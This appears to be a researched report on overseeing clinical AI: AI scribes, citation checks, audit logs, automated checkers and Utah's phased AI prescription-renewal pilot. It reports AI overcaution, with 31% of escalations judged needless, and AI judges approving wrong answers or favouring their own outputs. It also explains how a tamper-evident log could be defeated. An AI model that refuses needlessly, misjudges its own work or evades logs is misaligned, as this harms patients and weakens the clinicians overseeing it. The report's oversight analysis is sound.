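Another kind of explanation describes what would have changed the model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 60-year-old man who a model predicts is at high risk of heart disease. If asked what would make it predict low risk, the model might answer that his systolic blood pressure would have to be 110 instead of 135. A doctor could easily conclude that blood pressure determined the prediction and that the threshold is near 110.

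The researchers tested such answers by having seven models predict heart disease for all 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol in a simplified dataset, so they knew exactly where each model's prediction changed. When they asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the highest or lowest possible values in 34% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers didn't reverse the prediction at all. The best model found the smallest change in only 19% of cases.

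An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to a reviewer. If the man's cough does get worse when he lies down, the doctor has reason to consider reflux, whether or not the model used that fact. But she would be wrong to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that the model used all the information in the case, or as a guide to what it will do with the next patient.

### What a confidence score adds

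In principle, a busy doctor could use confidence scores to decide which suggestions to check first, provided the scores are lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. If a system displays 95% for every answer and is right 80% of the time, the score doesn't help the doctor identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

LLMs asked for their confidence tend to report a high number whether or not they are right, according to Liu, Han and colleagues. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. It correctly attributed a newborn's cleft palate and heart defect to one genetic syndrome, with a confidence of 85. When the researchers reworded the question in three ways without changing the clinical facts, the model chose a different genetic disorder for one version, but its confidence changed by only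 about 5 points. One example can't establish how often this happens, but a doctor who saw only that version would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

A developer can improve confidence scores by checking them against the outcomes of past cases. In the telemedicine study by Saenz and colleagues, a confidence threshold separated safer from riskier diagnoses. How the score is displayed also matters. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only some ways of showing uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on an LLM.

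### Real papers that don't support the claim

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested whether the sources an AI links to are the right ones for a reviewer to read. They used 36 invented cases about three pairs of rare nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse. For every citation, they looked up the paper's number in PubMed, the main database of medical research.

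Four models that weren't told to cite anything gave two PubMed numbers in total, both for papers on other subjects. When the researchers told three models to cite a paper for every claim, the models gave hundreds of numbers, but only 10% to 15% were for papers about nerve and muscle diseases. About 80% were for real papers in unrelated fields, and 6% to 8% didn't exist, so a doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have missed most of the wrong citations.

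The models had to cite from memory, so tools that search the literature should do much better. Ahmed and colleagues also judged relevance by looking for disease terms in the papers' titles, so they probably missed some relevant papers.

The researchers then built a database of facts taken from guidelines and research abstracts, each stored with the PubMed number of its source, and had GPT-4.1 write its answers from these facts. All 203 papers it cited were in the right field. When GPT-4.1 received much the same sources as plain text, it gave no checkable citations, because the researchers had left out the PubMed numbers. They conclude that traceability requires their kind of database, but a developer could instead attach the PubMed number to each passage of text.

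A citation can be on the right subject without supporting the claim. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims from their own system with the abstracts the system had cited. Only 53% of the claims followed directly from the abstract, and 1% contradicted it. In the other 46%, the abstract was on the right subject but didn't contain the claim. The researchers' advertised "99%" agreement combines the 53% and the 46%. Some of the missing support might be in the full papers, but GPT-4.1 had also written the answers it was checking, which is a weakness of the test.

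In one of the two contradictions, the system gave the frequency of an antibody as 6%, while the cited paper reported 4.2%. In the other, it cited a review of a similar but chronic disease to support a claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that comes on within weeks. A doctor would have to read the abstract with the exact claim in mind to notice either error.

In the study, three AI models scored how verifiable each answer was, from 1 to 5, without looking up its sources. They then scored the same answers again with an audit that listed which cited papers existed, their titles and whether they were relevant.

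| What GPT-4.1 wrote from | Score without the audit | Score with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| Plain text of the sources | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| Database with citations | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the audit, the evaluators scored answers with no usable citations almost as highly as answers with real ones. With it, agreement between the evaluators rose from slightly worse than chance to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. That improvement isn't surprising, because the audit practically gave them the answer, but the scores without it are a good reason not to have an AI judge citations by appearance.

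No clinician received the audit. Three neurologists separately rated answers without knowing which system had produced them. They rated answers drawn from the database 0.67 to 1.65 points more verifiable than answers from memory. One rater is a co-author who had helped refine the cases. None of the three saw a clear difference in how safe the answers would be for a non-specialist, and the study didn't measure how many errors the citations helped them catch.

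In a final test, the researchers put 15 false statements into the evidence. GPT-4.1 repeated two of them, including the dangerous claim that boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy shouldn't receive corticosteroids, which are a standard treatment. The researchers count all 15 as detectable because a reader could trace each statement to its citation, but the reader would still have to open the cited paper to catch the error.

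A clinician may not have time to check every claim, even with links to sources. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from memory contains 28 claims, which would take about 70 minutes to check by hand. They expect their citations to cut this by 50% to 64%, to between 25 and 35 minutes. In a 15-minute consultation, the clinician would still have to choose which claims to check.

### Links from the note to the conversation

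Links are better suited to visit notes, because the source is a single conversation that the reviewer took part in. Some AI scribes let the reviewer select a sentence in the draft and see the part of the transcript it came from. Abridge, a scribe company, calls its version Linked Evidence.

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* says the feature makes clinicians' review as efficient as possible. It gives no figures on how often clinicians open the links, or whether those who do catch more errors. It reports that Abridge's automatic checker, which corrects drafts before the clinician sees them, caught 97% of unsupported claims on the company's own test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. A hospital would learn more about the links from a trial that gave them to only some clinicians and included known errors in the drafts. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite a study of AI search in which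 participants rarely clicked on the sources, so clinicians may well ignore the links too.

Links to sources should work well for catching invented or distorted statements. Fox and colleagues published evidence from the transcript for each of the 618 errors they found in scribes' notes, so a reviewer who checked the relevant part of the transcript could have caught many of them.

A link may need to cover several lines of the transcript. In an example from Abridge, a patient says he has been taking Prozac, then corrects himself and says it is Lexapro. If the draft said Prozac and linked only to his first answer, the doctor would see "Prozac" in the transcript and become more confident in the error. The software should therefore also show what comes after the linked line.

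A link to the transcript also can't reveal a speech recognition error. To find one, reviewers would need a link to the audio, if the company has kept it.

Links from a note to the transcript don't show the doctor what the note leaves out. If the note omits the patient's penicillin rash, every link in it may still work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI models that check notes, which also miss omissions. One remedy would be to mark the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the note refers to. This would flag the remark about penicillin, but it would also flag irrelevant remarks, such as small talk about parking.

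### Checking a dose

Suppose a woman with diabetes tells her doctor, "I take two of the 500s, morning and night." The scribe misses the "two" and writes "metformin 500 mg twice daily", which is half of what she takes.

Without a link, the doctor reads the line four hours later and sees a normal dose of a common drug, so nothing looks wrong. She could search the transcript for "metformin", but that might not find the right line because the patient said "the 500s". She could also check the medication list, which would help if someone has kept it up to date. She will most likely sign without doing either.

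With a link, she selects the dose, reads what the patient said and corrects the dose to 1,000 mg twice daily. This takes perhaps ten seconds. At that rate, checking every sentence of a 29-sentence note would take almost five minutes, or more than an hour and a half for 20 patients, so she will probably open only a few links. The obvious ones to open are those for medicines and allergies, which were the largest group of errors Fox and colleagues found but made up only 18% of the total.

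The link shows what the patient said, but she may be wrong about what she takes. To check, the doctor needs the pharmacy record or the box of tablets. If her kidneys are failing, 1,000 mg twice a day may be too much, which the doctor can only tell from a recent blood test.

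## What do logs and automated checks add to clinician review?

A log lets people find, trace and count errors afterwards, and it can trigger a check if someone acts on what it shows, but it does not prevent hallucinations. An automated checker can do more for the individual patient because it can flag an error before the doctor signs, but it also misses errors and raises false alarms. In one test of AI judges, even the strictest approved nearly half of the failures that human experts had identified.

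### What a useful log contains

Nearly all electronic record systems keep an audit log. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, the log shows who opened a chart, when and from where, and what they viewed or changed, and it can be used as evidence in malpractice cases. The log can show that a doctor signed a note at 6:40 p.m., but not what the patient said or what the scribe first wrote.

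*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, which creates a record with nine fields each time an AI model runs. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed schema for AI agents that arrange care, such as a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not run in live care. The table adapts both designs to a scribe.

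| What to keep | Question it helps answer | Nearest field |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | What did people say, and what did the software hear? | MedLog's inputs, ClinGuard's context |
| Retrieved passages | Did the error come from an old record? | MedLog's internal artifacts, ClinGuard's evidence items |
| Model and prompt version | Which other notes may have the same fault? | MedLog's model and inputs |
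| Draft | Did the software make the error? | MedLog's outputs, ClinGuard's proposal |
| Clinician's edits | Did the clinician add, remove or miss it? | MedLog's outcomes or feedback |
| Time of signature | How long after the visit did the clinician sign? | ClinGuard's sign-offs |
| Later corrections | Who found the error, and when? | MedLog's outcomes |

Neither design has a field specifically for the clinician's edits. MedLog's outcome or feedback fields could hold them, but a scribe's log needs the full text before and after review.

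In ClinGuard's worked example, an AI agent proposes sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility without a mandatory screening form. The record of this proposal lists the data the agent saw, the rule it broke, the facilities it considered and the verdict ("revise"), and shows that a case manager still has to sign off. An investigator can therefore see why the system held the papers back and who has to act next.

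ClinGuard also makes it hard to rewrite the log secretly. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from the entry's text. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Wu and colleagues admit that someone with enough access could still delete the newest entries, or replace both the log and the software that verifies it. They therefore want hospitals to regularly publish the latest hash to an outside witness and give an oversight body a read-only copy of the log. Logging adds little delay. With 32 simultaneous users, adding an entry took about 9 milliseconds, compared with 27 seconds for the AI model's own work.

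These precautions protect the log, not the patient. If a scribe invents an aspirin allergy, a tamper-evident log will preserve the invention perfectly.

Ansari (2026) makes a related distinction in *Beyond Training*, which classifies 20 ways to govern AI systems in use. Monitoring produces evidence of what a system did, verification shows that the evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement limits what the system can do. Ansari finds that the big AI vendors offer logs of retrieved documents and citations, but none of these logs is tamper-evident, and the model itself writes the citations. A hospital should therefore store the passages the model received as well as the sources it cited.

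### Tracing a wrong allergy entry

Suppose the 58-year-old man with the cough tells his doctor that penicillin once gave him a rash, but the signed note reads "no penicillin allergy". Eight months later, a pharmacist discovers the mistake when asking him about allergies before filling a prescription. The hospital can find where the error arose by comparing four versions of the same fact.

| Where the fault began | Recording | Transcript | Draft | Signed note |
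|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "once gave me a rash" | "never gave me a rash" | No allergy | No allergy |
| Drafting | "once gave me a rash" | "once gave me a rash" | No allergy | No allergy |
| Review | "once gave me a rash" | "once gave me a rash" | Penicillin: rash | No allergy |

The investigator starts with the signed note and works backwards. If the draft listed the rash, the doctor removed it, perhaps while shortening the note. If "no allergy" was already in the draft, the doctor missed the error, and the investigator then compares the draft with the transcript. If the transcript also has the wrong word, only the recording can show whether the software transcribed him incorrectly or he misspoke.

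If the scribe also reads the patient's record, the wrong entry may have come from an old allergy list. The log would then need to show which extract from the record the scribe received, because the conversation alone wouldn't explain the error.

Each fault needs a different remedy. A better microphone might fix the first and new instructions for the model the second, but neither would stop a doctor from deleting correct entries. Recording the model and prompt version also helps, because if the fault began with a software update, the hospital can search every note drafted since then. The ordinary audit log can show who has opened the man's note in the past eight months, so the hospital can warn them.

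This investigation began only because a pharmacist asked a question. The log made the error traceable, but the evidence had been there for eight months and nobody had looked.

### Finding patterns that no single review would show

MedLog's best results come from cases where someone examined the logs. An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, used it for 114 days to record an early-warning system for organ failure (not a language model). Staff had complained of too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those to physicians.

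The log also showed that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as a patient's last laboratory measurement aged from under two hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could have noticed this pattern, and a clinician might have found a low score reassuring when the score was low because the data were old. Earlier tests of the software had excluded many of the cases in which this happens.

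A clinician who reviews one output at a time is unlikely to find such a pattern. The same is probably true when clinicians review a scribe's drafts. A doctor who restores a missing "possibly" fixes one note, while someone who compares a thousand drafts with their transcripts might find that the scribe routinely drops such words. Noori and colleagues didn't test MedLog on scribes, though, and faults in a risk score are easier to find because a computer can plot numbers without interpreting a conversation.

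### Edit rates and review times

Most hospitals are likely to monitor how much clinicians edit drafts and how long they take, which software counts automatically, rather than compare a thousand drafts with transcripts. Both measures are easy to misread.

A clinician may sign a draft note unchanged because it is correct or because they didn't read it, and the log looks the same in both cases. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, since Guo and colleagues found in interviews that clinicians edit for legal and workflow reasons as well as clinical ones.

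In Taylor's pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% in family practice. Yet they gave a perfect score to at least three-quarters of the drafts they rated. This suggests that they were rewriting accurate drafts in their own style, although the pilot included only three of these specialists and about two dozen of their notes.

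The formula can also be misleading. In that pilot, the vendor divided the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. If a doctor deletes half of a 200-word draft, she makes 100 edits and leaves a 100-word note, so she appears to have changed 100% of it. If she adds 100 words instead, she appears to have changed 33% (100 ÷ 300). A hospital that used this number to measure diligence would reward short notes. For technical reasons, the vendor could supply the figure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

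Counting characters instead of words wouldn't help. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing with AI outside medicine, points out that character counts don't distinguish a factual correction from a trivial change of letters.

Even edits that clinicians consider important may not improve the result. In the test of Google's G-AMIE reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians checked the notes and messages. Across all the groups tested, they believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. The physicians may have fixed things the panel didn't value, or the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

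A hospital could learn more from edit data by sorting the edits. Jeong and colleagues sort them by whether they change clinical content, whether the model's input supports the change, and whether the change reflects a personal preference. A clinical correction that the transcript supports is fairly good evidence that the clinician caught an error. But counting these corrections doesn't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because the errors they miss leave no edits.

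Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. A doctor who signs a 400-word note five seconds after opening it can't have read it all. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a note may stay open for six minutes while the doctor answers the phone.

Software that filters out interruptions can also filter out reading time. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* counted time in the text editor but left out everything after the last keystroke. This was a sensible way to exclude phone calls and conversations, but it would also have excluded any time a doctor spent silently rereading the finished note.

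Taylor's advice to watch for changes in editing is probably most useful when applied to one clinician at a time. If a doctor who usually edits 15% of her words suddenly edits 1%, somebody should compare a few of her signed notes with the recordings. ClinGuard's automated checks have a similar alarm, which goes off when the mix of verdicts differs from the unit's usual pattern or when the system starts approving everything.

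### Deleting recordings or keeping the evidence

Reviewers can compare signed notes with recordings only while the recordings exist, and scribe companies usually delete them after a set period. Deletion protects privacy, since a recording can contain a patient's account of an affair, details of a relative's illness or another patient's name overheard in the corridor, and a deleted file can't be stolen. Patients may also speak less freely if they know the hospital will keep the recording for years.

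But deletion also removes the best evidence that "never gave me a rash" was a speech recognition error.

Some of the usual ways to protect privacy don't resolve this. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of the data themselves, which reduces the number of copies, but nobody can recover a deleted recording from a reference to it. Keeping only a hash lets someone confirm that a recording produced later is the original, but not work out what the patient said.

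A hospital also can't rely on the language model's supplier to keep logs for long enough. Ansari reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with an option to retain nothing, while Google kept its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Those periods may be long enough to detect misuse, but a wrong allergy entry can remain harmless until the patient next needs an antibiotic, which may be after the logs are deleted.

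Which recordings a hospital should keep depends on whether it wants to estimate how often notes contain errors or trace individual errors. A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If a hospital kept 300 randomly chosen recordings and found errors in 24 of the signed notes, it could estimate an error rate of 8%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 12%, and then delete those recordings too. Tracing an error in a particular patient's note requires that patient's recording, and the hospital can't know in advance which patient's it will need.

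Hospitals could therefore keep all recordings for perhaps a few months, and hold any that a patient or clinician questions until someone has investigated. They could also keep a small random sample for audit, with the patients' permission. Noori and colleagues propose something similar for logs in general, with full records during pilots and after major updates, sampling in normal use, and long-term storage of summaries only. Hospitals would still lose the recording in the eight-month example, but the audit sample would show how often such errors happen.

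### How an automated checker works

A log is most useful after an error has entered the record. To catch errors earlier, developers can add software that compares a draft with its source before the clinician signs.

Usually, a language model checks the text claim by claim, as the cardiology verifier did. For example, in their study of AI-written text in hospital records, Liu and colleagues instructed the model to label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed" by a summary from the patient's own clinician. The model wasn't allowed to use medical knowledge to decide whether a claim was plausible. Certainty counted as part of the claim, so "cough due to reflux" would contradict "possibly reflux" in the summary.

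Checking in the opposite direction can find omissions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), the researchers calculated two shares:

- precision = claims in the new note that the source supports ÷ all claims in the new note
- recall = claims in the source that the new note supports ÷ all claims in the source

An invented aspirin allergy lowers a note's precision, while leaving out a penicillin rash lowers its recall. A checker that measures only precision would give a perfect score to a note that consisted of a single correct sentence. But low recall is hard to interpret, because a good visit note should leave out small talk.

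Some checks don't need a language model. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that had to support their answers with quotations from clinical guidelines. Ordinary software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, and an AI judge handled only the harder question of whether the quotation supported the claim. An AI scribe could similarly support its notes with quotations from the transcript.

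Fixed rules are reliable for the faults they are written to detect. When Wu and colleagues planted faults in proposals to ClinGuard, such as outdated patient data or an invented policy number, its rules caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in artificial records and 87.4% of 500 in real ones. However, the researchers had derived the faults from those same rules. No proposal in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test can't show that ClinGuard lets good proposals through. A rule that only requires an allergy section would also accept "no penicillin allergy" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin.

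### Judges that approve wrong answers

Language models are more flexible than rules, but a fluent answer can mislead them. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored AI-written reasoning about 40 cases of rare disease, with varying amounts of information removed. Four small language models then scored 142 failures, which the clinicians had scored 0.25 or lower out of 1. The models received the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

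| AI judge | Failures scored | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

HuatuoGPT, the medical specialist among the AI judges, approved every failure it scored. In one example, the reasoning of the AI being tested mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. The clinicians gave the diagnosis zero, but the AI judges gave it full marks.

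These figures probably overstate the problem for current tools. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, the other three models are even smaller, and larger models released since then should do better. Diagnosing rare diseases, the task in this test, is also harder than comparing a dose with a transcript. But the judges were given the correct answer, which no checker has in an ordinary clinic.

The test included only failures, so it did not measure how often the judges would have rejected good answers. A model can make that mistake too, or define errors too strictly. For example, Fox and colleagues' panel rejected 13 candidate errors that two clinicians considered real.

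Evidence from real clinical notes is harder to find. *VeriFact* (Chung, 2025) describes a system that checks AI-written text against the patient's electronic health record. Its accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), contains labelled statements from summaries of hospital stays. These summaries are closer to practice than exam questions are, but a scribe's draft has to match a conversation, and the record may not contain what the patient said that day. Abridge reports catching 97% of unsupported claims in a test that did involve a scribe, but the company ran the test itself.

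### False alarms and missed errors

Errors are rare among individual sentences, so even a good checker can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 notes contain 29 sentences each, and 1.5% of the sentences are hallucinations, about the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. Suppose also that the checker catches 90% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of the sound sentences:

- 435 hallucinations × 90% ≈ 392 correct alarms
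- 28,565 sound sentences × 2% ≈ 571 false alarms

The checker classifies 98% of sentences correctly, but only 41% of its alarms are correct. This is close to the 47% that Masimov and colleagues measured for their cardiology verifier. If most alarms turn out to be false, the doctor may start dismissing them without looking, even at a seemingly manageable rate of about one per note.

Errors the checker misses are more dangerous if the checker makes the doctor less careful. The table starts with 100 errors in the drafts and assumes that a doctor normally catches half of those she sees, as the physicians did in the old audit of dictated notes. The 39% is the estimated share of errors that the cardiology verifier catches.

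| Share the checker catches | Errors left if the doctor still catches half of the rest | Errors left if she stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | 100 |
| 39% | 30.5 | 61 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 |

If the doctor stopped reading, patients would be better off with the 90% checker, but worse off with the 39% checker, than with a careful doctor and no checker. A hospital therefore needs to know the checker's catch rate on its own notes before it tells doctors that the software has checked their drafts.

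### When the scribe and the checker make the same mistake

The first column of results is optimistic because it assumes that the doctor and the checker miss errors independently. If both tend to miss errors that look plausible, the doctor will catch fewer than half of those that get past the checker.

The scribe and its checker can also rely on the same transcript. If the transcript wrongly reads "never gave me a rash", the draft will repeat the error, and even a perfect comparison of the two will find nothing wrong. A stronger language model working from that transcript would miss the error too, but a second speech recognition program working from the recording might catch it, since two programs are less likely to get the same word wrong.

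An automated checker may also use the same model as the system it checks. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) warns that a checker based on an LLM can hallucinate too, and Ajmal M. and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT favoured its own outputs. Using a different developer's model as the checker should help, though it may still accept the first model's wrong answers if both were trained on similar text.

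Asking one model the same question several times is a weaker check, because the model can repeat the same mistake every time. A San Diego hospital used MedLog to record an LLM that extracted facts about sepsis care from patients' charts. Repeated answers agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the patient had refused treatment, but only 86.4% on whether there was an infection. Such disagreement is still a useful sign that a person should look at the case.

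Hospitals can test a checker by planting known errors in copies of old notes. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) does this with visit notes, for example by inserting a normal examination finding that nobody reported or deleting every mention of a dose. These errors barely changed the scores from older methods that count words shared with a reference note, and the invented finding can raise a score that counts medical terms. Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes the testers thought of, so a hospital also needs people to review a random sample of real notes, including some in which the checker found no errors.

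Those people should record their own judgement before they see the checker's. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, human auditors of mental health notes passed slightly more notes overall after they began to receive an LLM's recommendations. On some items, their pass rates shifted substantially while their agreement with the AI was high. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the auditors became more accurate or simply followed the software they were supposed to be checking.

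## When must a clinician approve the output, and when can approval be dropped?

A clinician should approve an AI system's output in advance whenever a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone could correct it. Approval can probably be dropped for a narrow task whose mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, if clinicians have already checked many similar cases and someone would notice if a patient were harmed. Few systems, if any, meet those conditions yet. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has some of the most detailed rules for dropping approval, but the 250 reviewed cases it requires are too few to rule out a serious error in one of every hundred renewals.

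### Four kinds of control

With approval before each action, the system can't act until a clinician agrees. With escalation, it handles most cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. With review afterwards, a clinician checks some or all of the outputs once they have taken effect. Someone can also have the power to stop the system.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, and asks an AI system for another 90 days' supply. Since her last visit, she has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, and her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. The table shows what each control could do for her.

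| Control | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each renewal | A physician calls her before the pharmacy gets the prescription | The AI never asked about bleeding, so the physician sees an ordinary request |
| Escalation | The system passes her to a physician when she mentions the ibuprofen or the black stools | She doesn't mention them, or the system doesn't see why they matter |
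| Review afterwards | A physician spots the problem and phones her | She has been taking the tablets for days, or nobody picked her case for review |
| Power to stop | Too late for her, but it can protect the next patient | Nobody connects her bleed with the renewal |

Review afterwards works best against slow harms. If a diuretic is gradually lowering a patient's potassium, it matters little whether a physician notices today or tomorrow. But later review can't prevent an allergic reaction to the first tablet. It suits renewals better than new prescriptions, because most patients renewing a drug have already taken it without a reaction.

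If the system fails to escalate a case that it should have, the case looks like any other approval, so a hospital that reviews only escalated cases will not find the ones the system missed. The confidence thresholds used in telemedicine have the same weakness.

### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, which is called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the office announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version signed in October 2025, despite its title.

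The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, asthma inhalers and contraceptives. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the patient answers the AI's questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medications, allergies, and changes in her health. The AI then recommends the renewal or escalates the case.

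Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong. The agreement also requires a log of every decision point and a language model check of every conversation.

Physician review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
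| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

### 250 patients or 250 per drug group?

The signed agreement originally set the first threshold at 250 patients in total, with no separate count for any type of drug. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) also gives 250 patients, but *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives 250 renewals for each drug class.

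The state has since changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase 2 separately, once physicians have dealt with 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Healthesystems was therefore right about the original agreement, and Dinsmore's version is close to the current rule.

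The change is a big improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, one of which contains just four blood thinners, including apixaban. If 12 of the first 250 patients had been taking one of those four, physicians would have checked only 12 blood thinner renewals before the AI could start making them without prior approval. Even if the AI had made no errors in those 12 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still have been about one in five.

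The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, Doctronic advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which is a little premature because the agreement allows this only from phase 2. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office decides on any extension, and there seems to be no public announcement of one yet.

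### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. As Fierce Healthcare reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
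|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the physician did not agree at first | 65 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought this was right | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought this was overcautious | 87 |

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the 65 cases the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and was not refusing outright. In phase 1, the patient waits while the physician gets it. In phase 2, the patient would already have the drug by the time the physician asked. In phase 3, with 5–10% of renewals sampled, a physician would review about three to seven of the 65, and nobody would review the rest.

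Sampling can still reveal a recurring fault. If the AI made the same mistake in 20 renewals, a 10% sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^20). With five such renewals, the chance falls to 41%. So Doctronic can use phase 3 sampling to detect a common fault in its software, but the sampling will protect few of the patients affected.

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, presents the reviewers as agreeing with the AI as often as with each other.

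That may well be true, but the 97% was counted in a way that favors Doctronic. The second physician apparently saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also checked the 655 approved renewals and wanted more information in 9% of them, another 59 would have been in doubt. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

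The AI and the physician can also agree on a wrong renewal because both lack the same fact, as with the unmentioned ACE inhibitor. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked the woman on apixaban about bleeding, the state would probably still count her case as an agreement.

Reducing the overcautious escalations carries its own risk. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of these cases. That would save physicians' time, and Utah's regulators also hope to see less overcaution eventually. But the 87 cases are presumably close to the AI's threshold for approval, and once the company changes that threshold, the earlier reviews will apply to an older version of the software. It would make sense to restart the review count for any kind of case that the AI begins to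 approve.

### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of a clean run that long is

(1 − *p*)^250.

With *p* at 1.2%, this chance is about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases is a shortcut for estimating this upper limit.

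| Reviewed cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The actual rate could be far lower, or zero. But anyone who drops approval after 250 cases is relying mostly on other reasons to think the system is safe, such as the choice of drugs.

The table also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, as physicians did with the clinically significant errors left in dictated notes, 250 cases with no reported serious errors are compatible with a serious error rate of 2.4%.

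Utah's newer agreements are stricter than Doctronic's, at least on paper. Doctronic's lists the rate at which its AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health, whose AI will prescribe acne creams, needs at least 95%, and two physicians will review every prescription at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

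Doctronic would fail both tests with an agreement rate of 91%, and with 97% it would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. A written agreement therefore has to specify whether a request for more information counts as disagreement and whether a second physician can overrule the first.

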